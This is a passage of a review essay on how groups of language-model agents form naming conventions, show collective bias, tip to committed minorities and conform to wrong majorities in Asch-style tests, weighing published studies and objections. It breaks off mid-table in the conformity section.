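Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the people with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, May 2025). The researchers later defended these experiments in a reply on data leakage. The experiments used Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024 and now old.

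The standard group had 24 agents, all running the same model, and a pool of ten names, each a single letter. The prompt described a "multi-round partnership game" of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2. Both players would gain 100 points if they picked the same letter and lose 50 if they picked different ones, and each player's goal was to maximise their own points. The prompt then listed the agent's last five rounds, with both players' choices and the payoff, and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. It never mentioned a group, although the program drew a new partner at random each time.

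The program also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every interaction, so agents couldn't coordinate by choosing whatever came first. The researchers prompted the model to think step by step, but they required the answer before the reason and cut the reply off after six tokens, so the agents chose without any written reasoning. To check that the models understood the game, the researchers asked them separately about the rules, the past rounds and the points. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, with Llama-2 weakest at counting how often a player had made a choice.

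Groups of all four models agreed on a letter, three of them by round 15 and Llama-2 later. Llama-3 agents also reached agreement in groups of up to 200 and with all 26 letters available. Matches were rare at first and then rose steeply, much as in a simulation of the minimal game with the same number of agents and names. People took somewhat longer, but most of the human groups could type any name.

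### Bias that appears only with a memory

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if they were interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. The simplest explanation would be that individual agents prefer certain letters. They clearly did when the pool contained the whole alphabet. Agents with no memory overwhelmingly chose A, and every group settled on it.

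Ashery and colleagues looked for other causes by reducing the pool of names to Q and M. They measured how often agents with an empty memory chose M, then ran 40 groups with each model.

| Model | First choices of M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

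None of the models' first choices differed significantly from an even split, and individual Llama-3 agents leaned slightly towards Q. Yet groups settled on M every time with two models and nearly every time with a third. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to favour one of several equivalent options more than its members do individually. The evidence for Claude is weak because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

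Llama-3.1's decisions show where the bias comes from. After a match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to the other letter 97.3% of the time. Agents treated Q and M almost identically through the second interaction, but favored M in the third. Agents that had played M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q in only 45%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the probability of choosing M rose to 56%. Successful rounds were then more likely to be matches on M, and agents tended to repeat a letter that had matched.

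"Individually unbiased" here describes only an agent's first choice, before it has any history, because that is all the test covers. The preference for M after two failures also belongs to the individual model, and a researcher could find it without running a group by giving one agent that history. Interaction is still essential because it determines which histories occur and how often, but the group is amplifying an asymmetry that its members already have and that the first-choice test misses.

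The effect also appeared with names other than Q and M. Groups of Llama-3 agents chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but chose F over J in only 24. Their agreement was still biased when the names were random strings and when the prompt was worded in two different ways. Instruction training didn't seem to cause the bias. A version of Llama-3.1 without that training had almost no preference between two random strings at first, but chose one of them 63% of the time in the second interaction.

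### Does pruning force the result?

Barrie and Törnberg raised two separate objections to the claim that these conventions emerge spontaneously. The first concerns pruning, and its argument runs as follows:

1. When two agents match, each keeps only the matched word.
2. The simulation code imposes this rule.
3. A match therefore makes later matches on the same word more likely, whatever the language model contributes.
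4. So it is trivial that the model picks that word again.

The second premise appears to be wrong for the language model agents. The original paper describes pruning only for the theoretical model used as a comparison. The agents received the plain record of their last five rounds, and no word disappeared from it after a match. The published table of Llama-3.1's decisions confirms this, because it includes histories in which a failure comes before a success, and pruning would have erased the failed word.

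Barrie and Törnberg cite NG_module.py as the source of the rule. The notes accompanying cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, a public copy of the study's code, link that file to the theoretical model and a different script to the language model agents. The notes don't rule out code shared between the two, but even if the program kept a pruned inventory in the background, the agents' prompt shows them a full history.

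Flint Ashery and colleagues are unclear on this point in their reply. They say that the update rule is an integral part of the naming game and "is implemented accordingly", which sounds almost like an admission. They don't give the simpler answer that the agents never had an inventory to prune.

Their main answer is that the result wouldn't be trivial even with pruning. Pruning explains why two agents that have just matched use the same word again, but different pairs match on different words, and the group still has to get from many words to one. The four-agent run supports this, since its rules include pruning and "miv" and "tok" were still tied after four steps. Pruning also treats all words alike, so it can't explain why M beat Q.

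A weaker version of the objection still holds. The agents almost always repeated a successful letter, so they behaved as if they had pruned, and the payoffs make this an obvious choice. But people also behaved this way, though nothing forced them to. After a failure, the minimal game's rules would keep both words and choose between them at random, whereas an agent that had matched on Q and then met M switched to M 94% of the time.

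### When pruning really is in the code

The pruning objection would apply to the game that De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) built in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. Their program manages and prunes the inventories and draws the speaker's word. The language model makes only the hearer's decision, by answering yes or no. Both agents keep only the speaker's word after a yes, while the hearer adds it to its list after a no.

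Two rates describe each model. One is π, the probability of a yes when the hearer already has the word, and the other is φ, the probability of a yes when it doesn't. In the minimal game, π is 1 and φ is 0. Three small open-weight models, in groups of 150 agents, departed from these values in different ways:

- Mistral-7B stayed close to the minimal game, with π near 1 and φ never much above 0.15.
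- Llama-3.1-8B often accepted unknown words at high sampling temperatures. At temperature 2, π was about 0.55 and φ started at about 0.50, which slowed agreement.
- Phi-3-14B almost never accepted an unknown word but often rejected known ones. Its π fell from about 0.75 at temperature 0.05 to 0.30 at temperature 2.

Phi-3 agents were slowest to agree at the lowest temperature, even though their answers followed the rules most closely at that setting. They accumulated more than 30 words each and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. So a hard-coded pruning rule doesn't guarantee quick agreement, because when it applies depends on the hearer's answers.

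These answers are little evidence about coordination, though. The prompt contains the hearer's list of words and the question "Do we add w to the list?", with the actual word in place of *w*. A sensible reply would be yes for a new word and no for one already on the list. The naming game needs the opposite, and the program adds the word only when the model answers no. The model therefore only supplies irregular answers to a game that the program runs. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change both rates, but they did not test any.

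### Do the models already know how the game ends?

The second and more important objection is data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg argue that models match the task to coordination games described in their training text, which also covers the strategy of repeating a successful choice and the fact that such games converge. Agents would converge whether they merely applied this material or developed a convention themselves, so the observed convergence can't show which happened.

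As evidence, Barrie and Törnberg asked 14 models about the rules, ranging from a Llama with three billion parameters to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then marked whether each answer identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a success and predicted convergence, and the researchers checked its marks by hand. The models did worst on convergence, even though the question gave part of the answer away by asking how the game "will converge globally". In the example printed in the paper, GPT-4.1 recognised a repeated coordination game but didn't mention the naming game.

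Flint Ashery and colleagues respond to each step. On recognition, they argue that the models have not identified the experiment they are in. The literature on naming games is about populations, but GPT-4.1's answer describes two players who search for a common choice and then keep it. They also asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. This is useful evidence that the models were not recalling the naming game, although the prompt describes a game with "Player 2" and hardly permits another answer. Agents may also revise this assumption as they play. Some participants in the human experiment reported guessing that their partner had changed.

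GPT-4.1 wrote that rational players "lock in" to their first successful choice for the rest of the game. According to the reply, a group following this advice would never agree, because different pairs would lock in to different letters. The groups did agree, so the agents can't have been following the advice.

That argument rules out only a rigid script. A looser rule, repeating a word after a match and switching after a mismatch, also has agents repeat a successful choice but lets them change it later. Llama-3.1's choices closely followed this rule, which the model could easily have learned from texts on game theory. The rule could also be a sensible reading of a prompt that rewards matches and shows five past rounds. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these sources.

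The reply is strongest on which letter a group chooses. Data leakage in Barrie and Törnberg's sense can explain why a group agrees, but it can't explain this choice. The letters earn the same points, so the models couldn't have learned from a publication that M should beat Q. The favourites also differ between models, and Claude's groups didn't always choose the same one. Training must still have shaped these preferences somehow, as the popularity of A suggests, but not by teaching the models a published result.

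Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups of Llama-3.1 agents with a complete consensus on Q, so that every agent remembered only successful rounds with that letter. Agents using a memorised strategy of repeating successes should have stayed with Q, but the groups switched to M on their own. This is good evidence against such a strategy. It also counts against the idea that the agents sensibly follow their incentives, since the first agents to leave Q could expect to lose points.

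Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions with no central authority. By that definition, it doesn't matter where the agents learned to repeat a success. It matters a great deal to Barrie and Törnberg, who ask whether the agents organise themselves as human groups do. The 2025 experiments support the agent claim that groups of these models converge on a word and favour some words over others. They don't establish the mechanism claim, because a learned rule for coordination games would produce the same convergence.

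### The shuffled lists in SILICA

Bin Tareaf's naming game copies the main features of this design, including the numbers of agents and names. It counts a convention as established when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions are matches, so the earliest a convention can be established is interaction 50. Six of the twelve models reached agreement at that point. Records of individual interactions survive for five of those six, and in each of the five, the first twenty interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten.

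The agents in these runs agreed from the start, so they had nothing to negotiate. But every agent saw the names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable replies with the first name on the list. Ashery and colleagues had avoided the problem of a shared order by shuffling the list at every interaction. Bin Tareaf's follow-up gave each agent its own order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name.

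Of the eight models in this follow-up, seven still agreed in every run. The five that had matched from the start now needed between 75 and 129 interactions, but they still settled on the same name as before, even though it no longer came first for everyone. They shared a preference for the label itself, much like the preference for A in the full alphabet. Gemma-2 went from 130 interactions to 250. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill, the reasoning model, took as long as before, but its groups settled on E instead of A.

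A shared preference makes agreement easier, but only an extreme preference would produce a convention by itself. Suppose each agent independently chooses the favourite name with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Two agents then match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9. If *p* is 50%, they match 28% of the time. A convention requires them to match 95% of the time, which would take a *p* of about 97.5%. Groups that started below 95% and later reached it must have changed their choices, and the longer times in the shuffled runs are consistent with that. The exact times are uncertain because there were only a few runs per model.

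Bin Tareaf also compares the agents with a simulation of the minimal game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Even with shuffled lists, the agents were between two and 28 times as fast, and Bin Tareaf concludes that their negotiation is related to human negotiation but doesn't match it. But the baseline looks too slow. In the study by Ashery and colleagues, a simulation with the same numbers of agents and names agreed about as quickly as language models that agreed by round 15, or about 180 interactions. Human groups of 24 needed 240 to 264 interactions. Gemma-2 took about as long as people did, and the fast models were two to three times as quick.

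### Agreement when agreement costs points

In another version of SILICA's game, agents earn points for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that groups still converged, which is strange if agents coordinate to earn points.

Suppose a mismatch earns 100 points and a match loses 50. Agents that choose at random from ten names mismatch 90% of the time and average 85 points per round. Agents that have all settled on one name lose 50 points every round. They don't need a clever strategy to avoid that loss, because almost any change of name helps and they can see their recent failures in their memory. So a group that followed the payoffs should stop converging.

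Data leakage is one possible explanation. The agents may have recognised a game in which players are expected to agree and ignored the sentence that changed the goal. But a strong preference for one label or a failure to understand the payoffs would have the same effect, even in a model that had never read about coordination games. Running the reversed game with shuffled lists would help to separate these explanations, because the agents could no longer agree simply by choosing the first name.

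Whatever the cause, the result undermines the view that these small models agree because matching is rewarded. SILICA's contamination test classifies agents as following the script if their choices fit the changed payoffs at most 30% of the time, and a group that quickly settles on one name would fall into that category. Continued agreement shows that the agents' behaviour is stable, but it is evidence against a human-like mechanism. The 2025 experiments always rewarded matches, so whether the larger models in that study would also keep agreeing is unknown.

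### When is a shared name a norm?

The same evidence matters for whether a shared name is a social norm or just a habit all the agents have. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on human psychology and has three criteria, each with a test.

| Criterion | Test | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Do members' choices become more alike? | A group that keeps using many names |
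| Social maintenance | Does the pattern disappear if members can no longer reward or penalise one another? | Animals that all drink at the only water source |
| Multiple equilibria | Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different outcomes? | Trading firms that all race towards the highest possible speed |

Social maintenance requires that members can affect one another, act as if something is at stake for them, and can influence what is at stake for others. The animals' behaviour is not a norm because the landscape explains it. The trading firms do put pressure on one another, but always in the same direction. Driving on the left or the right is a norm because either would work, and countries settled on different sides. A pattern that outlives its enforcement can still be a norm if the same community once enforced it.

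Anagnou and Salge conclude that the conventions in the 2025 naming game meet the criteria for norms: the agents converge on a name, they can make each other lose points, and different groups choose different names. They consider the third criterion only weakly met because of the collective bias.

The evidence for the second criterion is weaker than this suggests. Payoffs give agents a way to maintain the convention, but nobody has shown that the convention would disappear without them. Ashery and colleagues cite work in which groups of agents reached agreement with no incentive. In SILICA, groups kept agreeing even when they lost points for it, which is a harder test than removing the payoffs. The shared names in SILICA don't seem to be socially maintained, so by this definition they are not norms.

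Only some of the models in the 2025 study meet the third criterion. When the options were Q and M, some of Claude's groups settled on Q and others on M, but all 40 groups of Llama-3 agents chose M. The Llama-3 groups therefore fail the test, even though their agents started with no measurable preference. Group size can also change the result. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) that sufficiently large populations always settle on the same word.

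Even where all three criteria hold, the experimenter gives the agents a stake by awarding points for a match. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with a purchasing agent that is told to get a good deal but also tries to help the supplier's agent. It gets no score for either goal, so its training largely determines which one it treats as more important. A game that rewards agents for matching can't show which norms such agents would form among themselves.

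## Committed minorities, group size and networks

Once a group playing the naming game has agreed on a word, no member gains by switching alone. The convention can still collapse if enough members always use a different word. These members are called a committed minority, and the smallest share of the group they need to win over the rest is called the critical mass. In theoretical models, the critical mass ranges from 10% to 40%.

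### Tipping in human groups

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. The participants played much the same face-naming game as in Centola and Baronchelli's 2015 study. After each group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always typed a different one.

In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name in the final round. In each of the other five, the confederates made up 25% or more, and most of the other participants adopted their name. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. One successful minority had just one more confederate than a minority that failed in a group of the same size.

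A simple model explains why the threshold is so sharp. People remember their partners' recent choices and pick the name they have seen most often, since it would have earned them the most. Suppose they remember twelve rounds and switch after seeing the new name in at least seven. In a large group, a 15% minority alone produces seven or more such encounters about 0.07% of the time, while a 25% minority does so 1.4% of the time, about twenty times as often. Each convert then spreads the new name, which makes further conversions more likely.

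Let *p* be the committed share of the group, *q* the share of all choices that go to the new name, and *g*(*q*) the probability that the new name fills most of a person's memory. The group is in balance when

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) *g*(*q*).

For a small *p*, this equation has a solution with *q* only slightly above *p*, so the minority wins a few converts and then stalls. Above a threshold value of *p*, that solution disappears and the new name takes over. With a memory of twelve rounds and ties broken at random, the threshold is about 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues report for large groups. With a memory of five rounds, it is about 17%.

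The human participants behaved as if they remembered 9 to 13 rounds, but most of the language model agents remember five. Agents that followed exactly the same rule as people should therefore tip with a committed minority below 25%. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value.

### Thresholds in language models

Ashery and colleagues (2025) tested committed minorities using the letters Q and M. Every agent started with a memory full of successful rounds on one letter, and the committed agents pushed the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention. Groups of these models tended to choose M when they started without a convention.

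| Model | Group size | Memory (rounds) | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 5 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 5 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Claude comes closest to the human result. Four committed agents, or 17% of the group, were too few and five were enough, about what the simple model predicts for a memory of five rounds. The other models fit less well, mainly because the number needed depends on whether the group is abandoning Q or M. Llama-3.1 needed no committed agents to abandon Q but ten to abandon M. Llama-2 needed a majority, 16 of 24, to abandon M.

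The criteria for success also differ. Ashery and colleagues required 95% of recent interactions to match, while the human study required only that more than half of the uncommitted participants adopt the new name. The agents' thresholds might be lower under the human study's criterion.

In SILICA, Bin Tareaf tested minorities of 10% to 40% in groups of 24 and recorded the smallest one that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. Seven of the twelve models gave an estimate:

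- **20%:** Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B
- **30%:** Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B
- **40%:** Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3

None of these falls within the human range of 21% to 25%. No tested minority overturned the convention in Gemma-2 or Mistral-7B. Two other models never formed a convention, and the reasoning model was not given this test.

The conclusion that no model matches people is less certain than it looks. Bin Tareaf tested only a few minority sizes, so a model listed at 30% might tip a few points lower. The agents also remembered five rounds, so the 20% threshold found in two models may be closer to the human rule than 25% would be. The models at 40% are harder to reconcile with that rule. Many SILICA groups had settled on a name their members already preferred, so the committed agents had to overcome that preference as well as the convention.

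### What a reversal says about memorised scripts

Successful reversals are further evidence that the agents respond to what their partners do, even after a run of successes, rather than always keeping the first word that succeeds. Agents that followed that rule would never give up an established word, however many committed agents they met.

The agents are also unlikely to be reproducing the published tipping result from memory. Their prompt in the 2025 study never mentions a group or a minority, so they can't tell when a quarter of the group has changed sides. A memorised threshold of 25% wouldn't explain why the same model needs ten committed agents in one direction and none in the other.

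But a more flexible rule, such as copying partners' recent choices after a few failures, is enough to produce tipping, and reversals don't show where the agents got that rule. Reversals support the agent claim but don't settle the mechanism claim. Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B might even be following the rigid script, although a very strong preference for one name would produce the same behavior.

### Simulating thousands of agents

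Running thousands of live agents is expensive. In their study of group size, first posted in October 2025, Flint and colleagues avoided most of the cost by asking each model every possible question in advance. In each round of their game, an agent and its partner each use one of two words, so a round has four possible records. An agent remembers up to five rounds, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories.

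For each memory, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read the probabilities it assigned to the two words, rescaled to add up to one. Each simulated agent then drew a word using the probabilities for its current memory, without calling the model again. The researchers did this with eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

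Flint and colleagues checked the stored probabilities by having Phi-4 answer live 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible three-round memories. The live answers differed significantly from the stored values in four cases, when chance would produce about three at the 5% level. In all four, the model still favoured the same word. Groups of live agents also chose each word about as often as simulated groups did in the three combinations of model and word pair that the researchers compared. The detailed check covered only one model and one word pair, but there is little opportunity for error in the method because it uses the probabilities directly instead of sampling from them repeatedly.

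In groups of 24, interaction could amplify individual preferences, reverse them, or create a preference where individuals had none. Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" even more often in groups. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In the minimal naming game, agents with a fixed bias can only amplify it. Language model agents can also create or reverse a preference, because their preferences change with their memory. As with Q and M, these individual preferences describe only the agents' first choices.

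### The equation for a very large group

In a very large group, chance differences between agents average out, so it is enough to track the share of agents with each memory. Flint and colleagues describe how these shares change with a mean-field equation, which treats every agent as meeting a typical cross-section of the group:

*dx*ₖ/*dt* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *dx*ₖ/*dt* is the rate at which that share changes. The term −*x*ₖ is the loss, because agents with memory *k* leave that group when an interaction updates their memory. The double sum is the total gain from all pairs of memories. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first agent then has memory *k*.

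*P*ₖ comes from the stored probabilities. Suppose an agent with memory *i* says "her" 90% of the time and its partner says "his" 80% of the time. The agent's newest memory then becomes "I said her, my partner said his" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The shares stop changing when gains equal losses, for example when all agents remember only the same word. Such a consensus is stable if small disturbances die out. The equation contains no randomness, so a very large group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only one word has a stable consensus, or both do but this path always leads to the same one. For "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable in Llama, and large groups never agree.

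### How a tendency becomes a certainty

In smaller groups, the outcome depends on chance. GPT-4o has almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups of GPT-4o agents choose "African" more reliably.

| Agents in the group | Share of agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100%, after rounding |

These are the published figures from Flint and colleagues; the October 2025 preprint gave 62.6% for three agents. "African" wins about 1.5 times as often as "White" with three agents, and about 52 times as often with 100.

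A biased coin works in a similar way. If it lands heads 55% of the time, heads wins a majority in about 57% of three-toss series, 84% of 101-toss series and 99.9% of 1,001-toss series. Luck matters less in longer series even though the bias stays the same. In the naming game, unlike in coin tosses, early choices influence later ones, so the exact numbers depend on how the model responds to each memory.

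The critical size is the group size above which every simulated group that agrees chooses the same word. It is two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A test with 24 agents could therefore show a fairly even split between two words even though a deployment with 10,000 agents would always choose the same one. Outcomes also became more certain as groups grew when agents could add short explanations in ordinary language, but Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that setting.

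### Luck against preference

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the same change with two ideas from genetics. Drift is change through random sampling, and selection is change through a systematic advantage. GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat" as names for an object and earned no points for matching. Groups of eight settled on different words in different runs, while groups of 800 always settled on "Cat".

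In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for every word. A speaker draws one word, and the listener moves its probabilities part of the way towards that word. If the listener is split 50:50, hears "Cat" and moves 20% of the way, its probability for "Cat" rises to 60%. The listener is then more likely to say "Cat" to another agent, so one arbitrary choice can influence later ones. If speakers could transmit their full 50:50 split instead of a single word, an evenly split group would stay evenly split.

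One message shifts the average of a large group less than that of a small one, so random drift weakens as the group grows, and even a slight preference can decide the outcome. Drift is also weaker when each message contains several sampled words. When agents adapt more strongly to each message, drift matters more relative to a weak preference.

These results are a reason to be cautious about interpreting agreement, since it does not require collective reasoning. A small group may reach consensus by chance, and a large group may reach it through a bias too slight to notice in a single agent. The agents also agreed without earning anything, which is further evidence that such conventions do not depend on payoffs.

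### One group, many thresholds

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extend the mean-field equation to committed minorities by adding the probability of meeting a committed agent. They find that the critical mass also depends on group size. In small groups, the critical mass can vary from run to run, while in large groups it settles at a fixed value.

The committed share needed to overturn a consensus depends heavily on which two words compete. In large groups of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B agents choosing among names of emotions, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. For a different pair, the shares were 21% and 29%. One consensus gave way to another without any committed agents, and no committed share could restore the original.

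It therefore makes little sense to give a single critical mass for language model agents, or even for one model. The human experiment did not swap the established name and its challenger, so it is unclear whether people's threshold would also have changed.

### When agents have neighbours

In all of these groups, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored probabilities from the study of group size to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks where each agent meets only its neighbours.

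Sparse networks usually slowed agreement. When each agent had four neighbours, QwQ groups took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully mixed groups, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, none took more than 1.8 times as long. In the human experiments, no group-wide convention emerged when participants had four random neighbours. But the simulated agents had up to 100,000 rounds to reach agreement, far more than any person could play.

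In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, mixed groups of 5,000 or more agents always chose "she" over "he", but when each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

Networks can also make agreement possible. Mixed groups of 1,000 or more Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but groups with four fixed neighbours per agent always did. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, agreement disappeared, so it depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) treats memory length and network structure as jointly determining whether agents converge or split into local conventions.

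The critical mass depends heavily on where the committed agents sit in the network. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the median critical mass was 2.6% when the committed agents held those positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Little can be inferred about any of these cases from the 25% found in randomly mixed human groups.

### Predictable agents, arbitrary human conventions

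The evidence here supports a narrow form of the agent claim. Once the model, words, memory, group size and network are fixed, researchers can often predict which convention a large group will reach and how large a minority must be to overturn it. Changing any of these conditions can change the results, so a company would have to test its own configuration. The predictions apply only to groups in which every agent runs the same model.

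This predictability weakens the comparison with human conventions, which are partly arbitrary. Languages with millions of speakers, for example, use different words for the same thing. Large groups of identical agents lack this variety because every member has the same slight asymmetries, which add up across the group. If a thousand separate populations would all choose the same word, their agreement is better evidence about the model than about how a society settles on one of several equally good options.

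Small groups of agents look more human because chance can still lead them to different words. Apparent matches in the threshold can also be misleading. In fully mixed groups of 10,000 Llama-3.1 agents, Passaro and colleagues found that the median critical mass for overturning the preferred word was 23.7%, within the human range. The median for overturning the other word was 0.2%, even after they excluded the pairs that needed no committed agents.

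Nobody has run the naming game with very large groups of people often enough to rule out a similar effect. But people differ from one another in ways that copies of a model do not, so some of their preferences should cancel out. Populations that mix several models would be a fairer comparison, but Flint and colleagues leave them to future work.

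## Conformity to a wrong majority

In a naming game, every word is as good as any other, so an agent loses nothing by following the group. Solomon Asch's line test, from the early 1950s, examined whether people follow a group that is plainly wrong. Researchers have repeated it with dozens of language models, and the results range from no conformity to almost complete conformity.

### Asch's line test

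The participant joins a group of seven to nine confederates, who secretly work for the experimenter. Everyone looks at a standard line and three comparison lines of clearly different lengths, then says aloud which of the three matches the standard. The confederates answer first, and on the critical trials they all give the same wrong answer.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that people who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, while those in a group gave the majority's wrong answer on about a third of the critical trials. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 76% of participants went along with the group at least once in twelve critical trials, but only about 11% did so ten times or more.

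When one confederate gave the correct answer, conformity fell from 32% to about 5%, according to the summary in FORRT's *Conformity*. The size of the majority matters less, since conformity in people stops rising after three or four confederates.

The main finding has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the test with five confederates per group and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers lowered it to 25%. When the confederates gave opinions on political statements instead, 38% of the answers conformed.

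### Two reasons to follow a group

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, people follow others because they think the others may be right. In normative conformity, they follow others to be accepted or to avoid conflict, even if they think the group is wrong.

Asch's result is the standard example of normative conformity because the correct answer was easy to see. But some participants squinted at the lines and looked at them from different angles, apparently trying to see what the others saw. They may have doubted their own eyes, which would make part of the effect informational.

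Experimenters try to separate the two by letting some participants answer in private. If people conform less when nobody can see their answer, the difference is normative. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out two weaknesses of this comparison. The public and private groups usually consist of different people, and a participant who answers privately while everyone else answers aloud is in an unusual position. A language model avoids the first problem because it can answer the same question under both conditions without remembering the other attempt.

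### The line test in words and in pictures

Bose ran a text version of the Asch experiment. When the prompt described a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B ignored the majority in every one of 120 critical trials. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time, while the two Llama models almost never did.

The model conformed despite judging the lines correctly. In one reply, it wrote that it was following the group's consensus even though the correct line was 15 units long. It seems to have acted out the experiment and exaggerated the effect, conforming more than twice as often as people do.

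Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. Llama-3.3-70B conformed substantially only when the prompt both named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable persona. With both, it conformed 46.2% of the time on the lines and 3.8% on the symbols. The name and persona were the same in both versions, so the familiar content must have mattered, and the most likely explanation is that the model recalled Asch's experiment. The Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols when they answered alone, up to 10%, but a harder task usually increases conformity, so this should have raised conformity on the symbols.

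With an agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B still conformed 85.8% of the time on the symbols, compared with 96.7% on the lines. The model may have been following the prompt's hints about how to behave, whatever the task.

A test with pictures gave very different results. In the preprint *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each model saw an image of a reference line and two other lines, A and B, and had to answer with a single letter. Other versions used coloured squares or boxes of dots. Dolan (2026) reported on the preprint for the news site PsyPost in August, in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

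Bellina and colleagues kept only images that the model always answered correctly on its own. They then included as many as ten wrong earlier replies in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". They never mentioned Asch or conformity in the prompt. In every model, the probability of the wrong answer rose with the number of replies, and in some it came close to 100%. In a few of the larger models, it levelled off after three or four replies, as it does in people.

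An easier task may explain why Bose's models resisted when nobody named the experiment. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models of the same period on lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Answering alone, models with up to 4 billion parameters solved 48% of these items, while those with 27 billion or more solved 96%. Soffer and colleagues then showed each model seven wrong answers to items it had solved. Five models conformed more often than Asch's participants, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

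Difficulty also affected conformity in the picture test, even though the models got every image right when they answered alone. Qwen2.5-32B conformed more as the two colours became more similar, with a correlation of 0.97.

Bellina and colleagues conclude that a model's own confidence offers no such protection, but their measure of confidence is doubtful. They used the raw score that the model gives the correct letter. The software converts scores into probabilities by comparing them, so adding the same amount to the scores of A and B doesn't change how likely the model is to choose one over the other. A high score for A shows that the model is sure of A only if the score for B is much lower.

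### The wrong answer without a speaker

In all these tests, each extra confederate also adds another copy of the wrong answer to the prompt, so a model might be responding to the repeated text rather than to the confederates. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two effects in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the confederates.

Six open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions from seven collections on general knowledge and reasoning, then answered them again after a block of text was inserted. In the main condition, the block was the sentence "The answer is B" repeated six times and attributed to no one. B stands for the wrong option that the model had rated most likely. The table shows how often an initially correct answer became wrong.

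| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
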